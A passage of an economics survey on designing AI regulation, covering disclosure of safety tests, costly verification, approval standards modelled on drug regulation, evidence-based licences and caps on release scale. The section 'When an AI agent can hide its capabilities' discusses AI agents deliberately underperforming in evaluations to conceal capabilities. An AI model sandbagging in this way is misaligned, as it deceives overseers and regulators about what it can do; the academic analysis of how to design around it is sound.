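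The regulator also needs to know how many tests the developer ran. A harmful system with an even chance of passing each test would pass three in a row only an eighth of the time. But if the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best three, all three would be passes about 95% of the time. Milgrom analysed a related case in which a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can make this correction only because he knows how many observations there are.

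Registration gives a regulator the same knowledge. Medical researchers enter clinical trials in public registers before the trials begin, so that others can notice when results go unreported. A register of safety tests would let a regulator see that seven of a developer's ten results were missing. The register would have to list every test, though not the results, and developers would need to face a penalty if someone discovered a test they hadn't registered.

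Penalties for concealment can have unexpected effects. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who may have private information about an asset. If the seller conceals information, an investigator discovers this with probability q. The seller then pays the buyer damages of β times the overpayment, which is the price paid minus what the asset would have sold for with full disclosure.

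If the seller keeps the original payment, the expected net gain from concealment is (1 − qβ) times the overpayment. When qβ is less than 1, the seller conceals whenever silence brings a higher price, just as it would without damages. For example, if half of all concealment is discovered, damages of 1.5 times the overpayment do not deter a seller facing a given price. Dye noted that investors in securities cases usually recover only part of their loss.

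He also found that, over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less often. Buyers know they may receive damages later, so they will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. The effect depends on buyers receiving the money, so a fine paid to the state should avoid it.

In the running example, a developer that knows its system is harmful still gains 5 from releasing it. A fine for concealment deters it if the fine times the probability of detection exceeds 5. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the fine must exceed 25. A developer with assets of 60 can't pay a large enough fine if the probability is below about 0.08. Detection may be more likely after an accident, when investigators have a reason to search the developer's records, but by then the harm has already happened.

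### Which claims to check

Checking evidence also costs money, so the regulator has to decide which reports are worth checking. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a loan where only the borrower sees how much the project has earned, unless the lender pays to find out. If the lender can't check at random, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because nobody would gain by falsely claiming to have enough money. The contract resembles ordinary debt, with an inspection in case of bankruptcy.

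A regulator should likewise check claims of low risk and accept admissions of high risk. In the earlier case, half of all systems have a risk of 0.05 and half have a risk of 0.55. If a check costs 4 and always reveals the truth, and the regulator checks every claim of low risk, only developers with safer systems will make one, so checking will cost an average of 2 per finished system. This uses up most of the gain of 2.5 from releasing the right systems.

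Random checks can be much cheaper. A developer with a riskier system gains 7.25 if its false claim succeeds. If the regulator detects the false claim, the developer can't release the system and pays a fine F. The claim isn't worth making if the probability of a check is at least 7.25/(7.25 + F). Without a fine, the regulator has to check every claim, but with a fine of 60 it needs to check only about 11% of them, which lowers the average cost of checking to about 0.22 per finished system. Townsend also recognised that random checking could do better than a fixed rule.

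The regulator must commit itself to these checks. If the threat of a check keeps developers honest, every claim the regulator checks will turn out to be true, and it may be tempted to save money by stopping. Developers that expect this will start to lie. If the regulator published a rule for choosing claims by lottery, outsiders could more easily see whether it was keeping its commitment.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a principal who can't use fines or payments. The principal has one thing to give away, such as a contract, and wants it to go to the most deserving of several agents, all of whom want it. In the best scheme, one agent is the default choice and receives the contract without a check unless another agent's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a set threshold. If that happens, the principal checks the agent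 whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and gives that agent the contract if the claim is true. The principal therefore doesn't spend money checking claims too weak to change the default decision.

### What to audit, and when

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) asked in *Regulating Algorithms* what a regulator should examine when a firm uses an algorithm to make decisions. In their example, a lender chooses between a conservative rule and a risky one that gives credit to many borrowers. A quarter of the time, the lender's training data show that economic conditions are certain to be bad. Otherwise, the data show a two-thirds chance of good conditions. The lender prefers the risky rule in either case, but the regulator wants it only when the data are favourable.

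| Regulation | Lender's choice | Regulator's payoff | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before deployment, at cost c | Depends on the data, as the regulator wants | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | Depends on the data, as the regulator wants | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious because it punishes bad luck as well as bad decisions. A lighter penalty would work with these numbers, but Gillis and colleagues pointed out that it could fail if the data were less conclusive and the lender had limited liability. With an audit, the regulator instead checks whether the lender's choice was reasonable given the data it had at the time. If the regulator audits only after a bad outcome, a lender that chose properly is audited a quarter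 of the time, and the prospect of a penalty still deters bad choices.

Waiting for a bad outcome makes sense for loans, where each failure is tolerable and the regulator can punish the lender afterwards, but much less sense for a catastrophe that the firm couldn't pay for. Gillis and colleagues concluded that when a regulator has little room to punish afterwards, it should enforce such rules before deployment.

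They also considered algorithms too complex for a regulator to examine in full. Suppose the lender has a third option, an imprecise rule that neither side wants. A summary of overall behaviour might group the risky and conservative rules together because both differ so much from the imprecise one. That would be useless to the regulator, which needs to distinguish the risky rule from the other two. The best summary therefore captures the behaviour on which the firm and the regulator disagree, even if it describes the rest of the algorithm badly. If a product may cause rare but severe harm, a measure of average performance could easily fail to reveal it.

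### Learning from competing firms

Callander and Li (2024) argue that competition between firms can help a regulator extract information from a better-informed industry. In the running example, suppose the regulator will approve only the safest of several competing systems. Each developer then gains by proving that its system is safer than the others, so unravelling can begin even when the average risk is low enough that the regulator would otherwise approve a system without evidence.

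Competitors may also know about the risks of each other's systems. Suppose a developer hides that its system is harmful, but each of three rivals has an independent 30% chance of holding evidence of the harm and would benefit from revealing it. The regulator would then have about a 66% chance of learning the truth. Relying on rivals works less well if all the systems share the same flaw, because a rival that exposed it would also damage its own prospects.

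### When an AI agent can hide its capabilities

The developer may not know everything about its own product either. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown to the person who sets the rules. An agent can perform below its ability in an evaluation, but not above it. A high score is therefore verifiable evidence of a capability, while a low score is ambiguous, much like silence in Dye's model, because the agent may lack the capability or may not have shown it.

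Bergemann and colleagues proved a version of the revelation principle for this setting. The rules must deter lying alone, disobedience alone, and the two combined, where an agent misreports what it is and then disobeys the instructions that follow.

A designer that can set rewards freely can offer a large reward for revealing a capability, and agents that lack the capability cannot falsely claim it. Agents with the same capabilities but different preferences are harder to separate, because each can imitate the other. If each would follow its instructions after reporting honestly, the designer can separate two such agents only if swapping their treatments would not raise their combined payoff.

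The designer can achieve less if it can only decide what each agent may do. In a simplified case, Bergemann and colleagues found that if more capable agents have preferences closer to the designer's, evaluations let the designer do as well as if it had known the agents' capabilities and preferences from the start. It can give more capable agents more freedom, so they have a reason to show what they can do. If more capable agents have preferences further from the designer's, the best the designer can do is give every agent the same permissions, whatever the evaluations show.

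These results assume that an AI agent behaves as if it had coherent preferences, which may not be true of current systems. The agent doesn't have to understand its situation, though. Bergemann and colleagues note that training can produce similar behaviour by repeatedly removing the misconduct that developers detect and leaving the rest. A regulator that suspects more capable systems have preferences further from society's should not relax its restrictions on a system just because it scored poorly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

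## How much evidence to require before approval

A regulator that makes developers run tests and disclose every result still has to decide how good the results must be. A strict standard keeps out more harmful systems, but it also blocks harmless ones and can make testing so expensive that some developers never begin. Most of the theory comes from drug approval, where firms pay for clinical trials and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they can sell the product. An FDA for AI would face the same trade-off.

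### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when someone who pays for evidence should stop collecting it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses his solution as its benchmark. The decision-maker sets two thresholds for the probability that the product is good, then approves the product if the probability reaches the upper threshold, rejects it if the probability falls to the lower one, and keeps testing in between.

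Suppose a harmless system passes a test two-thirds of the time and a harmful one passes a third of the time. Each pass doubles the odds that the system is harmless and each failure halves them, so only the difference between passes and failures matters. In the running example, the odds start at 7 to 3. After two more passes than failures, the odds are 28 to 3, and the risk is just under 0.1. Society's expected gain from releasing the system would then be barely above zero.

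The right standard of evidence depends on the cost of testing as well as the size of the harm. If each test costs 0.4, society's best plan is to approve when passes lead by four (a risk of about 0.026) and reject when failures lead by two (a risk of about 0.63). This plan approves 5% of harmful systems, rejects 24% of harmless ones, and is worth 1.27 per system after the cost of testing. If each test costs only 0.04, society should wait until passes lead by eight or failures lead by seven. Each kind of mistake then happens less than 1% of the time, and the plan is worth 5.93 per system, compared with 7 if society knew which systems were harmful.

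### When the developer pays and someone else decides

Wald's decision-maker pays for the tests and also makes the decision. Henry and Ottaviani split these roles. In their main model, a firm pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator decides, and counts only the effects on everyone else. They compared three arrangements:

- **Firm authority:** the firm tests for as long as it likes and then makes a single request, which the evaluator must accept or reject for good.
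- **No commitment:** the evaluator can turn down a request and wait for more evidence.
- **Evaluator commitment:** the evaluator announces a standard before testing starts and keeps to it.

Henry and Ottaviani link these arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, firms could sell a drug when they chose, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made firms submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. After thalidomide caused birth defects, amendments in 1962 let the FDA set standards before research began.

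A firm with authority over when testing ends stops as soon as the evaluator is just willing to approve. An evaluator that cannot commit to a standard in advance holds out for more evidence, because the firm pays for the testing and only the delay hurts the evaluator. But a higher standard makes the firm give up sooner after bad results. An evaluator that can commit therefore promises a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply. Because it starts from the standard that suits it best, it loses very little by lowering it slightly, and it gains because the firm keeps testing for longer. Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides are better off with this commitment than without it.

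Whether firm authority is better still depends on the cost of research. Suppose the developer gains 8 from any approval, while everyone else gains 2 from a harmless system and loses 98 from a harmful one. Society as a whole still gains 10 from a harmless system and loses 90 from a harmful one. The evaluator ignores the developer's gain, so it approves only if the risk is below 0.02, which takes a lead of five passes. A developer with authority would stop testing at that lead.

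If tests cost 0.4 and delay costs nothing, the evaluator does best by committing to require a lead of six. Without that commitment, it would ask for more tests even after a lead of six, and a developer that expects to need a lead of seven doesn't start testing.

| Cost of each test | Lead in passes needed for approval | Developer gives up when failures lead by | Harmless systems rejected | Harmful systems approved | Society's payoff |
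|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5 | 7 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.46 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 7 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 5.79 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 24% | 2.4% | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.85 |

Society does better with the stricter standard when tests are cheap. When tests are expensive, that standard makes the developer quit as soon as failures outnumber successes, so half of all harmless systems never reach the market. Society then does better if the developer can stop at five. Henry and Ottaviani found more generally that giving the firm authority is best for society when research is costly enough, when delay matters enough, or when the firm gains enough from approval. The firm always abandons research too early for society, and it quits earlier when the evaluator has more power. The evaluator also tends to be too strict because it ignores the firm's gain.

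This argument is much weaker for a regulator that acts for the whole of society. That regulator already counts the developer's gain, so it would be willing to approve at a lead of two. A developer with authority would stop testing there, and if tests cost 0.4, society would lose 1.72 per system because the approvals would bring in less than the tests cost. Henry and Ottaviani found that in some cases like this, society gains if the regulator leaves the decision to a tougher evaluator that represents only consumers. The argument also depends on the evaluator caring about the harm. If customers made the decision and an AI system mostly injured other people, giving the developer authority would let through far too many harmful systems.

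A regulator that acts for society and can commit to a standard should keep the approval decision for itself. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, it should be lenient when the product's price gives firms little reason to do research and strict when a high price would lead them to do too much. If a product looks unpromising from the start, the regulator should set the standard so high that nobody tests it. The FDA can similarly stop a firm from starting trials on people. In 2013, it received 1,410 applications to start such trials, put 8.9% on hold, and later authorised about half of those.

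### Lowering the standard during testing

Henry and Ottaviani assume that the evaluator commits to one fixed standard. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, looks for the best rule when the standard can change as results come in and the firm can quit at any time. He finds that the regulator should start with a fixed standard and lower it only when the evidence is so bad that the firm would otherwise quit, and then by just enough to keep the firm testing. The standard doesn't rise again if the results improve, and once the evidence falls to a set minimum, the regulator lets the firm quit.

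In the example with tests at 0.4, the evaluator requires a lead of six, and the developer would quit when failures lead by one. If the evaluator then lowers the requirement to five, the developer will continue until failures lead by two. This raises the evaluator's expected payoff from 0.47 to 0.59 and society's from 0.85 to 1.00. Society's payoff is still below the 1.23 from firm authority, which fits Henry and Ottaviani's finding that their result holds under a changing standard when research is expensive.

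The systems that the evaluator approves after lowering its standard have a risk of 1.3%, compared with 0.7% for the others. McClellan's model similarly implies that mistaken approvals are more common after longer testing. A rising error rate among products with long trials therefore does not by itself show that a regulator has become careless. But unless the regulator had published the rule in advance, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this policy from giving in to firms with bad results.

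McClellan assumes that the regulator can keep its promises, and argues that the FDA can because it deals with so many drugs. If it broke its word on one, firms would stop trusting it on the next. A new regulator that supervised only a few developers would have less of a reputation to protect.

### Who designs the test

In these examples, the developer chooses how often to run a test but not what the test is. Designing the test would give it much more influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied this in their theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which one party picks any test it likes and the other sees both the design and the result before deciding. Henry and Ottaviani showed that the outcome under firm authority approaches the Bayesian persuasion outcome as the costs of research and delay shrink to zero, even though their firm can't commit to a design in advance.

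Suppose 30 of 100 systems are harmful, and the regulator will approve any system whose risk of being harmful is at most 0.1. The developer wants as many approvals as possible, so it designs a test that passes all 70 harmless systems and as many harmful ones as it can without their exceeding a tenth of all the systems that pass. About 7.8 harmful systems can pass, or 26% of the 30. Society gains 700 from the harmless systems and loses 700 from the harmful ones, so its net gain is zero.

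| Test | Harmless systems approved | Harmful systems approved | Society's payoff per system | Developer's payoff per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, free release | 100% | 100% | −20 | 8.5 |
| Developer's own design | 100% | 26% | 0 | 7.4 |
| Independent test | 90% | 10% | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Full information | 100% | 0% | 7 | 7 |

The regulator knows exactly how many harmful systems pass the developer's test. It still approves the systems that pass, because rejecting everything would also give society zero. The independent test in the table catches 90% of harmful systems and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. It makes more mistakes about harmless systems than the developer's test does, but it is worth 3.6 to society before its own cost. An independent test that wrongly failed 10% of harmless systems and caught fewer than about 77% of harmful ones would be worthless, because the regulator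 would have to reject even the systems that passed.

A regulator that doesn't control the test can partly make up for it by committing to a strict approval standard. Suppose it binds itself to reject any system with a risk above 0.01, and tests cost nothing. The developer will then design a test that passes about 2.4% of harmful systems, the highest share that still meets the standard. Society's payoff rises to about 6.4. But the regulator must be able to keep its commitment even when a developer presents a system with a risk of 0.05, which society would want to release. It must also understand the developer's test well enough to estimate the risk of a system that passes.

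### Bluffing

In the cases so far, the developer knew no more than the regulator when testing began. A developer that already knows its product is worthless may still pay for a trial and hope to pass by luck. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this bluff is profitable on average when αR is greater than C, where α is the probability that a worthless product passes, R is the profit from approval, and C is the cost of the trial.

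In their example, a trial costs $10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time, and an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it wouldn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable again. The same 5% test can therefore work well for one drug and badly for another, depending only on how much approval is worth.

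Bates and colleagues applied this to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that the trials needed for approval cost $50 million in total. The "standard" version requires two successful trials. The "modernized" version requires a single trial with stronger results. The "accelerated" version requires success in either of two trials. This is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but they note that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one non-significant trial.

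| Version | Chance that a placebo passes | Average gain from a bluff if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Modernized | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Accelerated | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

These figures probably overstate the temptation to bluff. Bates and colleagues chose a low trial cost because a bluffing company would prefer a cheap trial. They also left out lawsuits, damage to reputation, further checks by the FDA, and insurers that won't pay much for a drug with weak evidence. Tetenov (2016) had concluded that a false-approval rate of up to 15% would still deter bluffing for an average drug. But a regulator that loosens its standard should expect worse applications as well as more mistakes on the ones it already receives. Calculations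 that assume a fixed pool of applicants leave out the first effect.

Bates and colleagues also proposed a standard that adjusts automatically. The regulator grants a licence that caps the firm's profit at an amount that depends on the trial's results. The firm can choose any formula for the cap, provided that a worthless product would earn no more than the cost of the trial on average. With a $10 million trial, a firm could choose a test that worthless products pass 5% of the time and receive a cap of $200 million if its product passed. To earn up to $1 billion, it would have to choose a test that worthless products pass only 1% of the time. The firm picks the right level of strictness, and the regulator needs to know the cost of the trial but not the size of the market.

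These licences rely on the e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is worthless. The cap is the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. Bates and colleagues proved that a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of applicants gets the best worst-case result only from licences of this kind. In the worst case, many worthless products are put forward, and these licences keep them all out.

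But deterring bluffs is only a minimum requirement. Suppose the independent test in the running example costs the developer 1. A developer that knows its system is harmful gains 5 from release, so a 10% chance of passing is worth only 0.5, less than the test costs, and it doesn't apply. Society's payoff is then 5.6 after testing costs, compared with 2.6 if developers don't know which systems are harmful and all of them apply. The cost of testing discouraged useful research in Henry and Ottaviani's model, but here it helps by keeping out developers that know their systems are harmful.

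Now suppose that a harmful system passes 20% of the time. Bluffing still isn't profitable, so the standard is still good enough when developers know whether their systems are harmful. When they don't know, they all apply, and society loses 0.1 per system. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works, so the standard may need to be stricter. The developer of a new kind of AI system may also be honestly wrong about its risk, so a standard that only deters bluffing would often be too weak.

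### Which developers apply, and when

Carpenter and Ting (2004), in an early version of *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, modelled developers that know more than the regulator but are still uncertain. Each firm has somewhat better or somewhat worse private information about its product. At each stage, the firm can run a costly public experiment, submit the product for approval, or withdraw it. The regulator sees the experiments but not the private information, and decides only after the firm submits.

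Firms with the most favourable private information and early results tend to submit first. Others run more experiments to improve their record, or withdraw. The regulator can deter the worst products by rejecting some applications, but it can't screen out products that fall just short of its standard. Its errors therefore depend on which firms apply. Carpenter and Ting predicted that large firms would produce more mistaken approvals and small firms more mistaken rejections, presumably because large firms can more easily afford to keep developing a marginal product. Small firms may still have an advantage after long testing, because their willingness to pay for it makes their applications more credible.

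A regulator that favours large firms may therefore be responding sensibly to the applications it receives, without any firm having influenced it. According to McClellan, the 2007 article from this work found that the effect of firm size on errors depends on how long testing lasts, and found support for this in data on FDA approval times.

Carpenter and Ting's model implies that the quality of approved products stays the same however long testing lasts, whereas McClellan's implies that quality declines as testing goes on. The results differ because McClellan's regulator can commit in advance to accepting weaker evidence after bad results, and it keeps that commitment even though it would prefer a stricter standard by then. Carpenter and Ting's regulator instead judges each application when it arrives.

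McClellan also found that when firms have private information, the regulator may do best to offer a fast track. A firm that says it is optimistic about its product gets a low approval standard at first. If its results fall to a set level, it loses the fast track and faces a higher standard, though it can keep testing. A firm that lies about its optimism thinks bad results are more likely than an honest firm does, so the offer is worth less to it. This separates the two kinds of firm without payments. But when an honest firm has bad luck, the higher standard hurts both it and the regulator, who will be tempted to waive the standard. If firms expect a waiver, all of them will claim to be optimistic.

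### Subsidising trials

If expensive tests discourage useful research, the regulator can pay for part of them. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a developer runs trials one after another and can stop after any of them. The regulator promises to refund a fraction of the total cost only if it approves the product.

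Paying the subsidy only on approval makes it less attractive to companies that know their drugs are worthless. If a trial costs $10 million and worthless drugs pass it 5% of the time, a 10% subsidy paid in advance gives the company $1 million whatever the result. If the regulator pays only on approval, a company with a worthless drug would get $50,000 on average.

Running several trials creates another problem, because a worthless product that gets five separate chances to pass a 5% test will pass at least once about 23% of the time. Artola Velasco and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the e-values from all the trials and approving the product when the combined value reaches 20. For a worthless product, the combined value is at most 1 on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the developer stops running trials.

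One simulation applied the subsidy scheme to antibiotic development, where low sales discourage firms from investing. Approval was worth $240 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. Each trial cost $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and the developer could run up to four trials of at most 200 patients each. The best subsidy was 10.8% of the cost. It raised society's payoff by about 5.5% compared with the same series of trials without a subsidy, and it reduced the probability that the developer dropped out by about 22%.

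The scheme's gain over a single trial of up to 800 patients was much larger, exceeding 35% even when the single trial also had the best possible subsidy. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the developer test in stages, much as Wald's solution would suggest, rather than from the subsidy.

The simulation is less informative about products that could do serious damage. The simulated antibiotic was better than the existing treatment, so no approval could be mistaken. The model also assumes that society benefits equally from every approved product, and its only protection against bad ones is the 5% limit on false approvals. In the running example, the loss to society from a harmful release is nine times the gain from a harmless one, and a regulator would have to account for that loss before choosing a subsidy.

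### Licences that are bets on compliance

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies evidence-based licences to AI. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that sets how much it may earn, up to a maximum, based on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator offers only licences that would, on average, return no more than the fee to a provider whose model breaks the rules. A provider that knows its model breaks the rules therefore has no reason to enter, while one that knows its model complies can expect to make a profit.

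Suppose the rule requires a model to answer more than 80% of test questions correctly. The provider might choose a licence that grows by 10% after each correct answer and shrinks by 40% after each wrong one. At 80% accuracy, the average change is zero, so the provider can't expect to profit. At 90%, the licence grows by about 3.5% per question in a typical run and reaches almost 17 times the fee after about 80 questions. A provider that is less sure of its model can choose smaller gains and losses.

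Singh and colleagues proved that licences can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only under a condition whose main part is that a random mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant. An accuracy requirement meets the condition, because switching at random between two models that both score below 80% also gives a score below 80%. A rule that a model must refuse between 10% and 30% of borderline requests fails it, because a provider could switch at random between a model that refuses none and one that refuses 40%, and the mixture would refuse 20%. Test results that record only refusals would be the same for this mixture as for a single model that refuses 20%, so no licence based on them could exclude the mixture and admit the single model.

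A small simulation with three prohibited patterns of results demonstrated the problem. A regulator that checked results against each pattern separately licensed a provider whose results mixed all three, while a regulator that also prohibited mixtures did not license it.

Another experiment used two image classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with training photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. One classifier often relied on the background, which the regulator wanted to prevent, and the other, compliant model relied on it less. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the compliant model's licence reached the maximum, while the other model's licence never recovered the fee. The difference came almost entirely from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land, so a regulator that tested only typical photographs could hardly have told the two models apart.

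This is good evidence that the mechanism works when failures are common enough to appear in a few hundred tests. A catastrophic failure that happens once in a million uses would almost certainly not appear, so a dangerous model could earn the same licence as a safe one. The provider also risks only the entry fee, which may be tiny compared with the harm. The regulator must be able to limit what a provider earns, but the FDA, as Bates and colleagues point out, doesn't control prices or profits. When tests before release aren't enough, some of the evidence has to come from use. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) extends the approval model to decisions that a regulator can reverse later.

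## How much discretion to leave the firm

An approval standard treats release as a yes-or-no decision, but a developer also chooses how widely to release a system and with what safeguards. The best choice often depends on things the developer knows better than the regulator, which is a reason to leave the developer some discretion. In the yes-or-no version of the running example, discretion doesn't help because the developer always releases. It becomes useful when release can be wider or narrower and the developer wants a somewhat wider release than society does, but not always the widest possible.

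### A cap on scale

*On The Theory of Delegation* (Holmström, 1984) covers this problem for a principal, here the regulator, who can't use payments. Whatever the regulator asks, the developer will give the answer that leads to the decision it likes best. Any rule that bases decisions on the developer's answers therefore amounts to letting the developer choose from a set of permitted decisions, called a delegation set.

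In the standard case, the right scale of release, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (no release) and 1 (release to everyone). Only the developer knows θ, and it always wants θ + b. Society's loss is the square of the distance between the actual scale and θ. If the regulator sets a cap of c, the developer chooses θ + b when that is below c, and c otherwise. Society's expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

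The first term covers the cases below the cap, where the loss is always b², and the second covers those where the cap binds. As the cap rises, the expected loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. Holmström proved that no other delegation set does better in this case.

If b is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029. Full discretion would give a loss of 0.040. If the regulator ignored the developer's knowledge and fixed the scale at 0.5, the loss would be 0.083.

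| How much more the developer wants (b) | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss if the regulator decides after an uncheckable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

The last column uses Crawford and Sobel's model of claims that nobody can check. When b is 0.1 or 0.2, a regulator that hears the developer's report and then decides does worse than one that lets the developer decide, because the report has to be so vague. As b grows, the developer's information becomes less useful to society. Once b reaches 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and every developer chooses it, so no discretion is left.

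The regulator would not want to raise the cap after seeing a developer reach it. With b at 0.2, developers at the cap have right scales between 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8, the same as the cap. Below the cap, however, the regulator has to accept the developer's choice even though it would prefer a smaller scale. If a developer chooses 0.5, the regulator can infer that the right scale is 0.3 and would like to impose it. Developers that expected this would exaggerate, leading to the outcome in the last column of the table.

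### When a simple cap is not the best rule

A cap works here because the developer responds to the evidence as society would but adds a constant. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found in *Optimal delegation* that permitting an unbroken range of decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. With less alignment, the best set of permitted decisions can have gaps.

Suppose a developer has already bought equipment for a medium-sized release and wants a scale of 0.4 + 0.2θ. It responds to the evidence in the right direction but much too weakly, so it always wants a scale between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected loss under full discretion is 0.053, and a cap or a floor doesn't reduce it. If the regulator instead forbids these intermediate scales and permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the developer chooses 0.75 when θ is above a half and 0.25 otherwise, and the loss falls to 0.021.

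A gap can also give a developer a reason to do research. Ball and Gao (2024) studied an agent that has to be induced to gather information, and found that the best set may then have a gap as well as a cap. In the standard case with b at 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, a developer whose loss is the squared distance from the scale it wants would choose 0.7 if it skipped its research. Learning θ lowers its expected loss by 0.062, so if the research costs 0.065, the developer skips it, and society's expected loss is 0.123.

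Now suppose the regulator also forbids everything between 0.6 and 0.8. An uninformed developer can no longer choose 0.7, so research is worth 0.071 to the developer, who therefore does it. The gap sometimes forces an informed developer to choose a worse scale, but this adds less than 0.001 to society's expected loss, which totals 0.030.

The regulator can also attach burdens to particular choices. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, showed that requiring completely wasteful paperwork for certain actions can be optimal. A developer with strong reasons for a large release will put up with the paperwork, while one that only slightly prefers a large release may not. The regulator can also let the developer choose its own limits in advance. In Kováč and Krähmer's *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (2013), the agent knows at the start how well it will be able to interpret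 later information. It first picks a delegation set from a menu, then acts within that set.

### When the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn

All of these rules require the regulator to know a lot about the developer, such as the size of b. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for a rule that works when the regulator knows very little. In their model, a firm expands a technology in steps that it can't reverse. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and both the firm and the regulator learn more about which it is as the technology expands. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is less averse to risk, but the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. The regulator judges each rule by the worst result it could produce, given anything the firm might learn and want.

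The best rule by this test is a hard limit on scale with no tax on expansion below it. The limit is the scale at which the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own information.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator choosing the scale directly, because the firm might learn nothing beyond what the regulator knows. Second, the hard limit always does at least as well as that direct choice. If the firm reaches the limit, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops earlier, it must have seen something discouraging, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would have wanted to stop too.

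A tax can fail this test even if the regulator sets it correctly given what everyone knows at the start. Suppose a developer can release a system in one region or two, and the system is harmful with probability 0.3. If it is harmless, it is worth 10 in each region, all of which goes to the developer. If it is harmful, it has no benefits and costs society 20 if released in one region or 100 if released in two, and the developer bears a tenth of that cost. Society's expected payoff is 1 from one region and −16 from two. Adding the second region would benefit society only if the probability of harm were below 0.11.

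With no regulation, the developer would enter both regions. A tax of 5 per region makes it stop at one, as society wants, if it learns nothing new. But suppose operating in the first region reveals the harm in 22% of the cases where the system is harmful. If no harm is revealed, the risk falls to 0.25. That is still far too high for society, but the developer enters the second region at any risk below about 0.28, even with the tax.

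| What the developer learns in the first region | Risk if there is no bad news | Society's payoff with a tax of 5 per region | Society's payoff with a limit of one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Detects 22% of harmful systems | 0.25 | −10.7 | 1 |
| Detects 88% of harmful systems | 0.05 | 5.1 | 1 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the middle case weak optimism. The firm becomes gradually more confident, by just enough to continue, while a regulator with the same information would stop. They proved that this is the worst kind of learning under a broad class of rules without a hard limit, and that a little learning can be worse than none. Weak optimism can also turn a small difference in preferences into an enormous loss. In one example, consumption grows exponentially with the technology if it is beneficial and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful, and society has a coefficient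 of relative risk aversion of 2. As the maximum scale rises, society's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but falls without limit if it is 1.4.

As the bottom row of the table shows, when the developer has good information, society benefits from it under the tax but not under the hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo concede that preparing for the worst case is often a bad guide to policy, but they think it suits technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because a long period without disaster naturally produces weak optimism. They also suggest that weak optimism could explain why some AI scientists who worry about the dangers continue to develop the technology. This behaviour is weak evidence for the model, since fear of losing to competitors would also explain it.

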